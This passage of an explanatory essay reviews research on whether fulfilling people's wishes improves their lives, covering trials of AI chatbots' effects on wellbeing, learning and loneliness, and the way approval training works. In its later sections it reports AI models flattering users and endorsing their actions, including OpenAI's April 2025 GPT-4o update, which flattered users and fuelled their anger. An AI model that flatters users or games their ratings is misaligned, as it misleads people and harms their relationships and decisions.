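A strong desire can therefore be a poor sign of future enjoyment. It is unclear how often this happens with ordinary requests, because most of the experiments used sugar or drugs, and the researchers had to judge an animal's pleasure from its face. Berridge and Robinson also use "wanting" in a narrow sense, for a pull that a sight or smell can trigger, like the urge a former smoker feels when someone lights a cigarette. Marta's plan to pay for her brother's studies is different, because she has reasons for it and would still have them the next day. The distinction matters more for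 impulse purchases and compulsive habits, and researchers have begun to look for it in people who use chatbots.

### Choosing something other than happiness

Sometimes people know that a choice won't make them happiest and make it anyway. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) described pairs of options to people and asked which they would choose and which would give them more wellbeing. The study surveyed 2,699 people, according to a Chatelaine interview with one of the researchers.

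In one pair, the first job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that leave time for only about 6. Someone who expects to be happier in the first job but would take the second is knowingly giving up happiness for something else.

Across all the pairs, people chose the option they predicted would make them happier 83% of the time, though the figure was much lower for some pairs. People therefore seem to care a great deal about their own happiness. Careless answers don't fully explain the exceptions, because Benjamin and colleagues found that choices also depended on how much purpose, control over their lives and social status people expected to have, and on how happy they thought their families would be.

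Imaginary choices have no consequences, so people might say they would take the high-minded option but act differently when the choice is real. The same researchers therefore studied a real decision. Medical students in the United States rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a central system uses the rankings to assign places. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Happiness Isn’t Everything*, one of the researchers, Alex Rees-Jones, discusses how well happiness explains these rankings.

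The 561 students also ranked the hospitals by how happy and how satisfied with life they expected to be there. They weighed factors such as prestige differently when ranking by preference than when ranking by expected happiness. Rankings by expected life satisfaction were closer to their real choices, perhaps because people judge their lives partly by whether they have achieved their goals.

So when a granted wish doesn't make someone happier, they may not have made a mistake. A medical student who chooses a prestigious hospital and is miserable there for three years may have expected to be. As with Marta's joyless job, hedonists and desire theorists would disagree about whether the student is worse off.

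### Getting the change one was unsure about

Researchers can also look at how people fare when they get a particular thing, rather than asking them to predict it. The economist Steven Levitt invited people struggling with a decision to let a coin settle it. 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* reports that people first received advice on making hard choices, and that 22,500 of those still undecided flipped the coin. Two and six months later, Levitt asked them whether they had made the change and how happy they were on a scale of 1 to 10.

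People who had made a change were happier than those who had not, but this proves little, since people whose lives are going well may find it easier to change them. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) avoids this problem by comparing people whose coin toss favoured making a change with people whose toss favoured carrying on as before. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, the first group was more likely to make the change and, six months later, was happier and more satisfied with the decision.

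Many people ignored the coin, so the difference between the two groups understates what the change did for those who obeyed. Suppose 60% of people quit their jobs after heads and 50% after tails, and the heads group is 0.2 points happier on average. The coin changed the behaviour of only one person in ten, so each of those people must have gained about 2 points to produce that average. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

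This calculation assumes that the coin affected people's happiness only by changing what they did. But some people may have been relieved that the matter was settled. The change would also look better than it was if people who regretted quitting were less willing to answer the later surveys.

Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. This fits the finding that people overestimate how bad they will feel when things go wrong. Fear of a failed move or a lonely year after a break-up could keep someone from acting on a wish that would improve their life. But the participants in Levitt's experiment were so undecided that they were willing to flip a coin, so it shows little about people who are sure they want to leave, and even less about people who are happy where they are.

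### Attaining wealth or closeness

Some goals may do people more good than others. In *The path taken*, Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2008) compared "intrinsic" goals, such as personal growth and close relationships, with "extrinsic" ones, such as wealth, fame and good looks. They surveyed 147 graduates of two American universities twice, one year and two years after graduation. The graduates rated how important each goal was to them and how far they had attained it.

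People who came closer to their intrinsic goals had better psychological health, but those who came closer to their extrinsic goals did not, and they showed more signs of ill-being, such as anxiety. Niemiec and colleagues suggest that relationships and growth satisfy basic needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others more reliably than money and fame do. Describing the findings, the University of Rochester (2009) wrote that progress towards wealth, looks or admiration "can actually make a person less happy".

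The evidence doesn't establish that gaining money or status made the graduates anxious, because nobody assigned their goals at random. A graduate who works eighty hours a week may be anxious because of the hours, whether or not the money does any harm. Anxiety may also lead people to chase status. The graduates reported their own progress, and someone in a good mood is more likely to feel close to their friends and so to report progress in friendship. Two years after university is also early to judge how wealth affects people.

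Among the Swedish lottery winners, winning money slightly raised life satisfaction. So if getting rich does make people unhappy, the cause is more likely to be what they do to get the money than the money itself. This matters for an AI assistant because people who ask for help getting rich usually have to earn the money by working long hours.

### Wishes for seriously ill children

Make-A-Wish is a charity that asks seriously ill children what they would most like, such as a trip or a meeting with someone famous, and arranges it. *The effects of the Make a Wish intervention on psychiatric symptoms* (Shoshani, Mifano and Czamanski-Cohen, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 66 children aged 5 to 12 who had recently been diagnosed with a life-threatening cancer. About half had a wish fulfilled during the study, and the others were on a waiting list.

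The first group made their wishes at the start, and the charity fulfilled them five to six months later, which gave the children time to look forward to them. Five weeks after that, these children had fewer symptoms of depression (by 0.70 SD) and anxiety (0.41 SD) and more positive emotions (0.80 SD). The children on the waiting list had not improved significantly on any measure and felt fewer positive emotions than at the start. Make-A-Wish Australia, which has an interest in the result, adds that the children who had their wish felt less physically limited.

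The effects on depression and positive emotions are larger than those of the German cash payments on mental health and life satisfaction. However, 66 children is a small sample, so the estimates may be too high, as in the British lottery studies. The children also knew whether they had got their wish, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. Those on the waiting list might have been disappointed that other children were ahead of them.

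Five weeks is also too short to show whether the benefit lasts. But a few better months are valuable in themselves for a child being treated for cancer. Much of the benefit may have come from looking forward to the day.

Other studies have also found benefits. Heath et al. (2024), in *Exploring how wish-granting interventions foster wellbeing for children*, list more energy and less nausea, fear and sadness. They note that most of the ten studies in an earlier review included only children with cancer, so the results may not apply to children with other illnesses.

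The trial also doesn't show how much it mattered that the children chose their own wishes. A treat picked by adults, such as a surprise trip to the seaside, might have cheered them up just as much. Testing this would require a third group that received such a treat. In the Kenyan aid experiment, getting the preferred option made no discernible difference to wellbeing.

### Which wishes are better guides

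People probably judge better when they want to get out of a familiar bad situation. A person who has disliked a job for two years doesn't have to predict how it feels, only what will come next. The coin-toss experiment suggests that people in this position are more often too hesitant than too rash. The fear of missing out on something is a worse guide, because people recover from most disappointments faster than they expect.

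Wishes for company also seem fairly reliable. Single students predicted fairly accurately how happy a relationship would make them, and graduates who grew closer to other people had better psychological health. Both findings could partly reflect happier people finding friends and partners more easily, but they are consistent with the German evidence that people with partners stay more satisfied after the excitement of the wedding fades. Wishes for money are less reliable, mainly because people expect too much of it and may give up too much to get it.

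A sudden craving deserves less trust than a wish that someone still has a week later. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies compared how people's lives went after each kind of wish.

Wishes for the sake of others are different again, because they don't aim to improve the wisher's own life. Marta probably overestimates how much she will enjoy the salary, and correcting that might change her mind if she wanted the money for herself. But she wants it to pay for her brother's studies, and the fees will be the same however much she enjoys the salary.

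## What trials with AI users have found

Marta can misjudge what a new job will do for her with or without an assistant's help. But an assistant may also give her advice she acts on, keep her company in the evenings, and answer questions she would otherwise have asked her sister. Researchers have begun to test how such help affects people, mostly in randomised trials.

The trials' results are easy to misread because an assistant can fail to help in different ways. It harms Marta if she would have been better off closing the laptop and looking out of the window. If she would have been just as well off, it has neither helped nor harmed her. It can also cheer her up a little but take the place of something better, such as an hour on the phone with her sister. A trial's control group determines which of these outcomes it can detect.

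### Advice that people follow

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults representative of the British population. Each person chose one subject, either health, career or relationships, and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing that subject with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the most widely used. A randomly chosen control group spent 20 minutes talking to the same model about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for another survey two to three weeks later.

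By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot made suggestions whatever the topic, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed them. People were not much more careful when the matter was serious, as 62% of those who had described their problem as very severe followed the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health, stress and similar subjects into one wellbeing score. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so differences can be read roughly as standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower). At the later survey, it scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Personal advice is therefore unlikely to have raised later wellbeing by more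 than 0.04 compared with a chat about hobbies. That is less than half the average effect of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing in poorer countries.

The early difference doesn't show that the advice did harm. Luettgau and colleagues report that talking about hobbies lifted people's wellbeing for a while, and a twenty-minute conversation about a hobby is bound to be more cheerful than one about a marriage. The trial also can't show that advice is useless, because it had no group without a chatbot. If both kinds of conversation had helped equally, the trial would still have found no difference between them. But wellbeing in both groups was roughly back to its starting level at the later survey, which makes a large lasting benefit from either kind unlikely.

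People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the later survey. The same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, so the difference isn't good evidence that the advice worked. People with the energy to follow a chatbot's suggestion may have been doing better for other reasons.

The researchers checked whether the advice had harmed a few people by counting those whose answers to short questionnaires had moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety. The rate was similar in every group, at about 6 to 8%. But the researchers also used a filter to block harmful replies. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The trial therefore shows little about unfiltered advice, and even less about people in crisis who talk to a chatbot every night.

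Two to three weeks is a short time for the benefits of career advice to appear. Levitt's coin-toss experiment measured happiness six months after people made a big decision. If GPT-4o had persuaded Marta to ask for a housing allowance, she might not even have had an answer by the second survey.

The trial also tested personalised advice by letting the chatbot see the questionnaire answers and personal details of half the advice group. These people followed the advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at the later survey was 0.05 higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Knowing more about someone may therefore make an assistant's help a little better, but personalised advice did no more for wellbeing than talking about hobbies.

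### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a chatbot actively tries to build a relationship with its user. Of the 2,028 British adults in the main trial, a third had used AI in the past year for companionship, social interaction or emotional support.

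Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers. As it writes, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers. They trained another list, called a steering vector, that makes the model warmer when added to these lists and colder when subtracted from them. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant.

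Each participant talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotions or British politics, and randomly decided whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once, bringing the total to 3,534 participants.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over that period, ratings of the warm versions fell by about 3 points (0.17 per conversation), while ratings of the cold versions rose by nearly 4 (0.19 per conversation). So hedonic adaptation to the warmth explains only about half of the change. People found the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful throughout.

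Meanwhile, people grew more attached to their chatbots. They became sadder each week at the end of their conversations, and somewhat faster if their chatbot was warm. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions were about 6 points sadder than users of the cold ones. They were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting something more without liking it more, as Berridge and Robinson's theory describes.

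That interpretation slightly overstates the average results. People still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, which is not very surprising because they were about to lose the chatbot.

The results for individuals support the interpretation better. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less but grew sadder to part from it. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when they also discussed their emotions with it.

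Warm chatbots did not improve people's mental health or social lives more than cold ones did. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The effect on social health, which combined loneliness and contact with friends and family, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. People's mood just after a conversation was about 2.5 points out of 100 better with a warm chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

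Discussing emotions with a chatbot for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotions group was no worse off than these people (0.01 SD better, −0.04 to 0.07), and the politics group was 0.09 SD better off. This suggests that the emotions group missed a benefit rather than suffered a harm.

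It is too early to recommend daily political talk, though. Participants were not randomly assigned to the month-long trial or the shorter one. The paper's interval for the benefit of political talk, 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on the estimate of 0.09, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

### Trials that found benefits

Chatbots look better when the alternative is doing nothing. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Over a week of daily conversations, people felt less lonely after using the chatbot.

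*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) also found benefits from Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The trial enrolled 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression had improved by over 0.8 SD more among Therabot users than among people on a waiting list.

These results are compatible with the disappointing ones. Kirk and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, whereas De Freitas and Heinz compared chatbots with alternatives that might do little for anyone, such as being put on a waiting list. People on a waiting list may also feel let down, as some of the children waiting for Make-A-Wish might have been. And people who start out depressed or lonely have more room to improve than a cross-section of the British public.

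Therabot's users also wanted what the researchers were measuring, which was better mental health. An assistant can fulfil a request for help with depression only by improving the person's wellbeing. Most requests are for something else, such as a letter or a recipe, and fulfilling them improves wellbeing at best as a side effect.

People who use AI tend to think well of it. In the MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% said AI had been a good influence on their lives overall and about 4% said it had been a bad one. They may be right in ways that a loneliness or depression scale would miss, for instance if AI gets them home from work earlier. But people can't easily tell how they would have fared without it. In Luettgau's trial, people who had followed advice about hobbies were as likely to say it had made them feel better as people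 who had followed advice about their problems.

### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how people fare without AI assistants. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked about half, chosen at random, to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants, and the researchers could also see whether people had used ChatGPT on another device.

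Few of these people used AI for companionship. Getting things done was the most frequent use for 84% of them. Relationships and personal reflection made up only about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected.

People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group. They also saw more people in person (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported by others (by 0.10 SD). They did not spend detectably more time working, although most of them had used AI for work.

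Some of them said this happened because they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT. Only 7.7% of the answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of an AI. Others mentioned having more free time or paying more attention in conversations. About 42% said their social lives had changed little or not at all.

If this is right, a user can lose something even when an assistant fulfils every request well. Suppose Marta's bicycle chain keeps slipping. She used to ring her sister, who knows about bicycles, and they would talk about the chain for five minutes and about other things for forty. Now an assistant tells her how to fix it in thirty seconds. She gets what she asked for but loses the rest of the conversation, which was never part of the request. Her sister loses it too, though she may also be relieved not to be asked about the chain.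 The trial measured only the users, so it cannot show how their friends and relatives felt about being asked for help.

The estimate for loneliness is fairly uncertain. Its published p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, and Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD. In the control group, 26% dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks. If most of the controls who left were becoming less lonely, the effect would look larger than it was. The researchers got similar results when they reweighted the data to allow for differences between those who stayed and those who left.

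Participants also knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, while the controls could earn less than $6. Some may have made a special effort to see friends because they were in an experiment about life without AI.

Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the groups still differed in loneliness by 0.16 SD. The difference may have lasted because people in the two-week group kept some of their new habits. They said they were still using AI less than the controls. Among those who shared their ChatGPT data, the two-week group also used ChatGPT less, but this difference was not statistically significant.

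The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing, but this is much weaker evidence of no effect than Kirk's narrow intervals. At the last survey, the estimated improvement in mood was 0.08 SD, with an interval of about −0.07 to 0.22 calculated from the p-value. Giving up AI might therefore have had no effect on people's mood, or it might have helped more than the average cash transfer.

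In the trial, people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more from giving it up, but the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. If AI displaces human contact, we might expect the heaviest daily users to gain the most from a break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so long-standing users have more to change when they stop using it.

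### Answers in place of practice

An assistant can also take over work that would have taught its user something. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. While practising maths, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave answers when they asked. Others used a version instructed to give hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. A third group had only their usual books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

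| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot did what students asked, but it left them worse at maths than students who had no chatbot. That comparison makes this clearer evidence of harm than any of the wellbeing trials provide. The students did not notice that they had learned less. When the chatbot gave hints, the harm largely disappeared, but students did no better in the exam than those who used books.

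Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn*, similarly reports from a survey that students who relied on AI answers without thinking about them were less able to learn independently. The survey does not show whether the reliance on AI came first, and students who find independent study hard have more reason to rely on it.

Adults at work report both gains and losses in skill. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a study of people who use its Claude models. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an account of the study on a Chinese news site, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It also interviewed 535 people about their skills. Of these, 80% said they had learned a new skill or improved an old one, and 15% said that a skill had got worse. Some of the gains might not last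 if people stopped using AI, since 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on it.

Between March and September, Claude users' ratings of their own competence fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among those aged 18 to 24, the drop was 0.27. Anthropic could not find a link between this decline and changes in how much people used Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less competent. The study had no comparison group of non-users, and it did not test anyone's skills.

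Losing practice at a skill doesn't always leave someone worse off. If Marta never wants to format a spreadsheet again, she can let that skill go without regret. The loss matters more when she will need the skill later, or when having it is part of what she values about her work. One person Anthropic interviewed missed writing code by hand but felt there was no going back.

### Advice that flatters

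People sometimes ask for an opinion hoping for agreement, and AI models often give it. Agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, 2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

In later experiments, people discussed interpersonal conflicts with an AI model, including real ones from their own lives. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies higher and were more willing to use the model again.

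Suppose Marta has quarrelled with her brother over the money for his studies, and an assistant tells her he is being ungrateful. She leaves the conversation pleased with the assistant and less likely to ring him, which may be reasonable if he really was ungrateful. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions soon after they read the replies and did not follow them for months to see whether they lost friends. The experiments therefore show that flattery changes what people plan to do about a conflict, but not how much worse their lives become.

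Longer studies have begun to fill this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more of an effort and less satisfying over time. Zhao and colleagues cite this study as another longitudinal one that found little change in general wellbeing.

In Luettgau's trial, an overall measure of sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the chatbot's advice. But when the researchers analysed the measure's parts separately, people followed advice more often if the chatbot had flattered them. This finding was exploratory, and people who invite flattery may also be more likely to take advice.

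Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when people asked for relationship guidance. The Claude user study shows a similar decline. According to Huxiu, the share of conversations containing clearly sycophantic replies fell between spring and September from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. Most of the published trials used older models, so their results may overstate how much current assistants flatter.

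### Heavy use and deliberate use

Anthropic's study did not find the lower wellbeing among heavy users that we might expect if using AI a lot were bad for people. Time spent on Claude's chat service, number of active days and number of conversations were almost unrelated to life satisfaction, sense of competence, self-understanding and quality of relationships. Even the top 5% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing, although that group was small.

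How people used AI mattered more. People who told Anthropic that they used it deliberately and felt in control of how much they used it scored higher on all four measures. The correlation was 0.36 for self-understanding, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for competence and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences between people that deliberate use accounts for, which is about 13% for self-understanding but only 3% for life satisfaction.

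Even these links may partly reflect the habit some people have of giving high ratings to everything in a survey. When Anthropic adjusted for that habit, the links with competence and life satisfaction weakened. What remains could run in either direction. Using AI on purpose may be good for people, but someone who knows what they want from life probably also knows what they want from a chatbot. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected from others may open a chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend.

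Of 578 users interviewed separately about their relationships, 48% said AI had not changed those relationships. Others said it had helped them, such as by preparing them for a difficult conversation or helping them understand someone else. But 7% had started turning to AI for help instead of to people, which fits Zhao's findings, and 5% said AI had caused friction or distance. Across the whole follow-up sample, people's ratings of their relationships did not change significantly over six months.

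Associations can also make AI look worse than it is. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. For illustration, if 20% of the others screened positive for anxiety, 52% higher odds would mean that about 28% of those who asked AI did. Worried people look up symptoms, so the gap would exist even if the answers made them calmer. The researchers do not claim that AI causes either condition.

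### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments randomly assigns some people an assistant that grants their wishes and others one that aims at their wellbeing.

| Experiment | What the groups received | Main outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies | Following advice; wellbeing after two to three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder versions of a chatbot | Liking, attachment and mental health over four weeks |
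| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Loneliness, social contact, mood |
| Bastani and colleagues | Answers, hints or only books | Maths exam |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering or less flattering replies | Willingness to repair a conflict |

Bastani's experiment comes closest to testing this question, because one chatbot gave students what they asked for and the other gave them what teachers thought would help. But exam results are a small part of a life, and people can agree more easily on what a maths student ought to learn than on whether Marta ought to move. Cheng's experiments also compare pleasing responses with less pleasing ones, but the outcome they measure partly concerns the interests of the person the user has quarrelled with.

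A direct test would have people bring their own requests to one of two assistants. The first would carry out every request, while the second would carry out most but suggest something else when it expected a request to make the person's life worse. In Marta's case, the first would write the acceptance letter and the second would advise her to stay. Months later, the researchers would ask both groups about their lives, including everyone who had stopped using the assistant. Without those people, the second assistant would look better than it was if it annoyed users and only those who agreed with it kept using it.

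The trial would have to be large. Suppose the two assistants differed by 0.05 SD, as personalised and general advice did in Luettgau's trial. If researchers measured wellbeing only once, at the end, they would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they also measured it at the start, because they could adjust for people's initial wellbeing. Participants would also have to agree beforehand that their assistant might not do what they asked.

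## An assistant that aims at stated wants

Nobody has yet run a trial to show which kind of assistant makes people's lives go better, so developers have to choose a target without that evidence. The obvious target is whatever people ask for. It requires no theory of wellbeing, and people can say straight away whether they like the answer they got. Developers can collect millions of these judgments, and they have built a training method around them.

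### How approval training works

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may add more questions about capitals. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good answers. OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

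The next method is approval training, in which developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, or on a second model that predicts those ratings. Suppose 100 raters read Marta's request for an acceptance letter and compare two answers. Answer A is the letter she asked for, and answer B is a letter that asks for the housing allowance before accepting. Seventy-five raters prefer A because it does what she asked.

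The second model, called a reward model, reads a request and an answer and produces a score, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. To match the 75 raters out of 100, the gap between the scores has to be about 1.1, because 1 / (1 + e^−1.1) is 0.75. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same probability as scores of 6.1 and 5. OpenAI fitted InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for 33,000 requests. A fitted reward model can score answers that no person has read.

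Finally, the assistant answers a new batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this step. With only two possible answers, it comes to

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

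where β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table applies this to Marta's letter.

| Push (β) | Share of A if the model began at 50% | Share of A if the model began at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 75% | 3% |
| 2 | 90% | 8% |
| 4 | 99% | 45% |

A moderate push makes the assistant's answers match the raters' votes, but a harder one turns a three-to-one majority into nearly unanimous answers. A quarter of the raters thought Marta should ask about the allowance first, yet at β = 4 an assistant that started out equally likely to give either answer suggests this only about once in 80 times.

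Developers of current assistants repeat these steps over many rounds and combine approval with other rewards, such as rewards for maths answers that a program can check.

### Ratings that come too early

In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one request and one answer, and the reward depends only on those, not on what happens to the user afterwards. Marta reads her letter, likes it and presses the thumbs-up button within a minute. Nobody asks her about the letter three months later, when she discovers how much of her pay rise goes on rent.

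This matters little when the user can see the result at once. If Marta asks for a spreadsheet formula, she can check whether it works before she rates it. If she asks for advice about a job, a quarrel or money, she rates the answer before she knows the result, so her rating mostly reflects how the answer reads.

People may also approve of answers that differ from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Yet in the sycophancy experiments described earlier, people rated flattering replies more highly. If Marta asks for an honest opinion of how she treated her brother and gets flattery, she may still press thumbs-up. An assistant can therefore do well in approval training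 without giving people what they asked for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update, released over two days from Thursday 24 April 2025, made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

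OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first, simpler explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

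Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have backed them up. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly broke the company's written rules.

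A company that trains a model on users' approval and then tests it for approval is measuring the same thing twice. If people like flattery at first, the model will learn to flatter them and the test won't catch it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy directly and to block releases over such problems even when users' ratings are good.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI wrote that the thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the problem, but it did not publish a version of the update trained without them. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

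### How much flattery comes from ratings

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings are only partly to blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on published copies of three small models from every stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On a test of flattery in personal advice, the models scored 41 to 53% before they had seen any example answers, about 75 to 84% after learning from the examples, and 74 to 88% after preference training.

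But the flattery may still have come from approval training, passed on through the example answers. Tülu 3, one of the three models, learned mainly from examples written by GPT-4o and other AI models, which developers had already trained on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues also didn't test what OpenAI did, which was to train a very widely used model on live ratings from its own users.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user in three large collections of human comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

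| Who compared the answers | All claims | Moral or personal claims where the user was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid workers imagining that they had made the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Real users of a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Paid raters in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is harmless because users are often right. The worrying number is 23.4, which comes from real users voting on answers they had just received. Of the three, this is the closest to ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. People who are in the wrong about a personal matter seem fairly keen on answers that say they aren't, but outsiders paid to compare answers do not.

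Shapira and colleagues' formula also shows how training a model hard on slightly biased ratings can produce a flatterer. Suppose the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, as it did among the paid workers in the first row. That corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. At β = 4, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the agreeable one about 80% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real answers differ in many other ways that a good reward model also scores.

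### Alignment myopia

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that flattery is one symptom of a more general problem. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what people prefer in the moment and paying too little attention to later consequences. Someone who gets answers from an assistant can save effort now but lose a skill over the following year. Constant reassurance can be soothing at the time but make it harder to put up with ordinary friends, who sometimes disagree. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise.

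Their paper reviews other people's research and contains no new experiment, and they say that training methods are not the only cause of these harms. The trials with AI users found mostly small average effects on wellbeing over several weeks. But the argument about training doesn't depend on the harms being large. If an assistant slowly made its users lonelier, a rating given after one minute would not reveal it.

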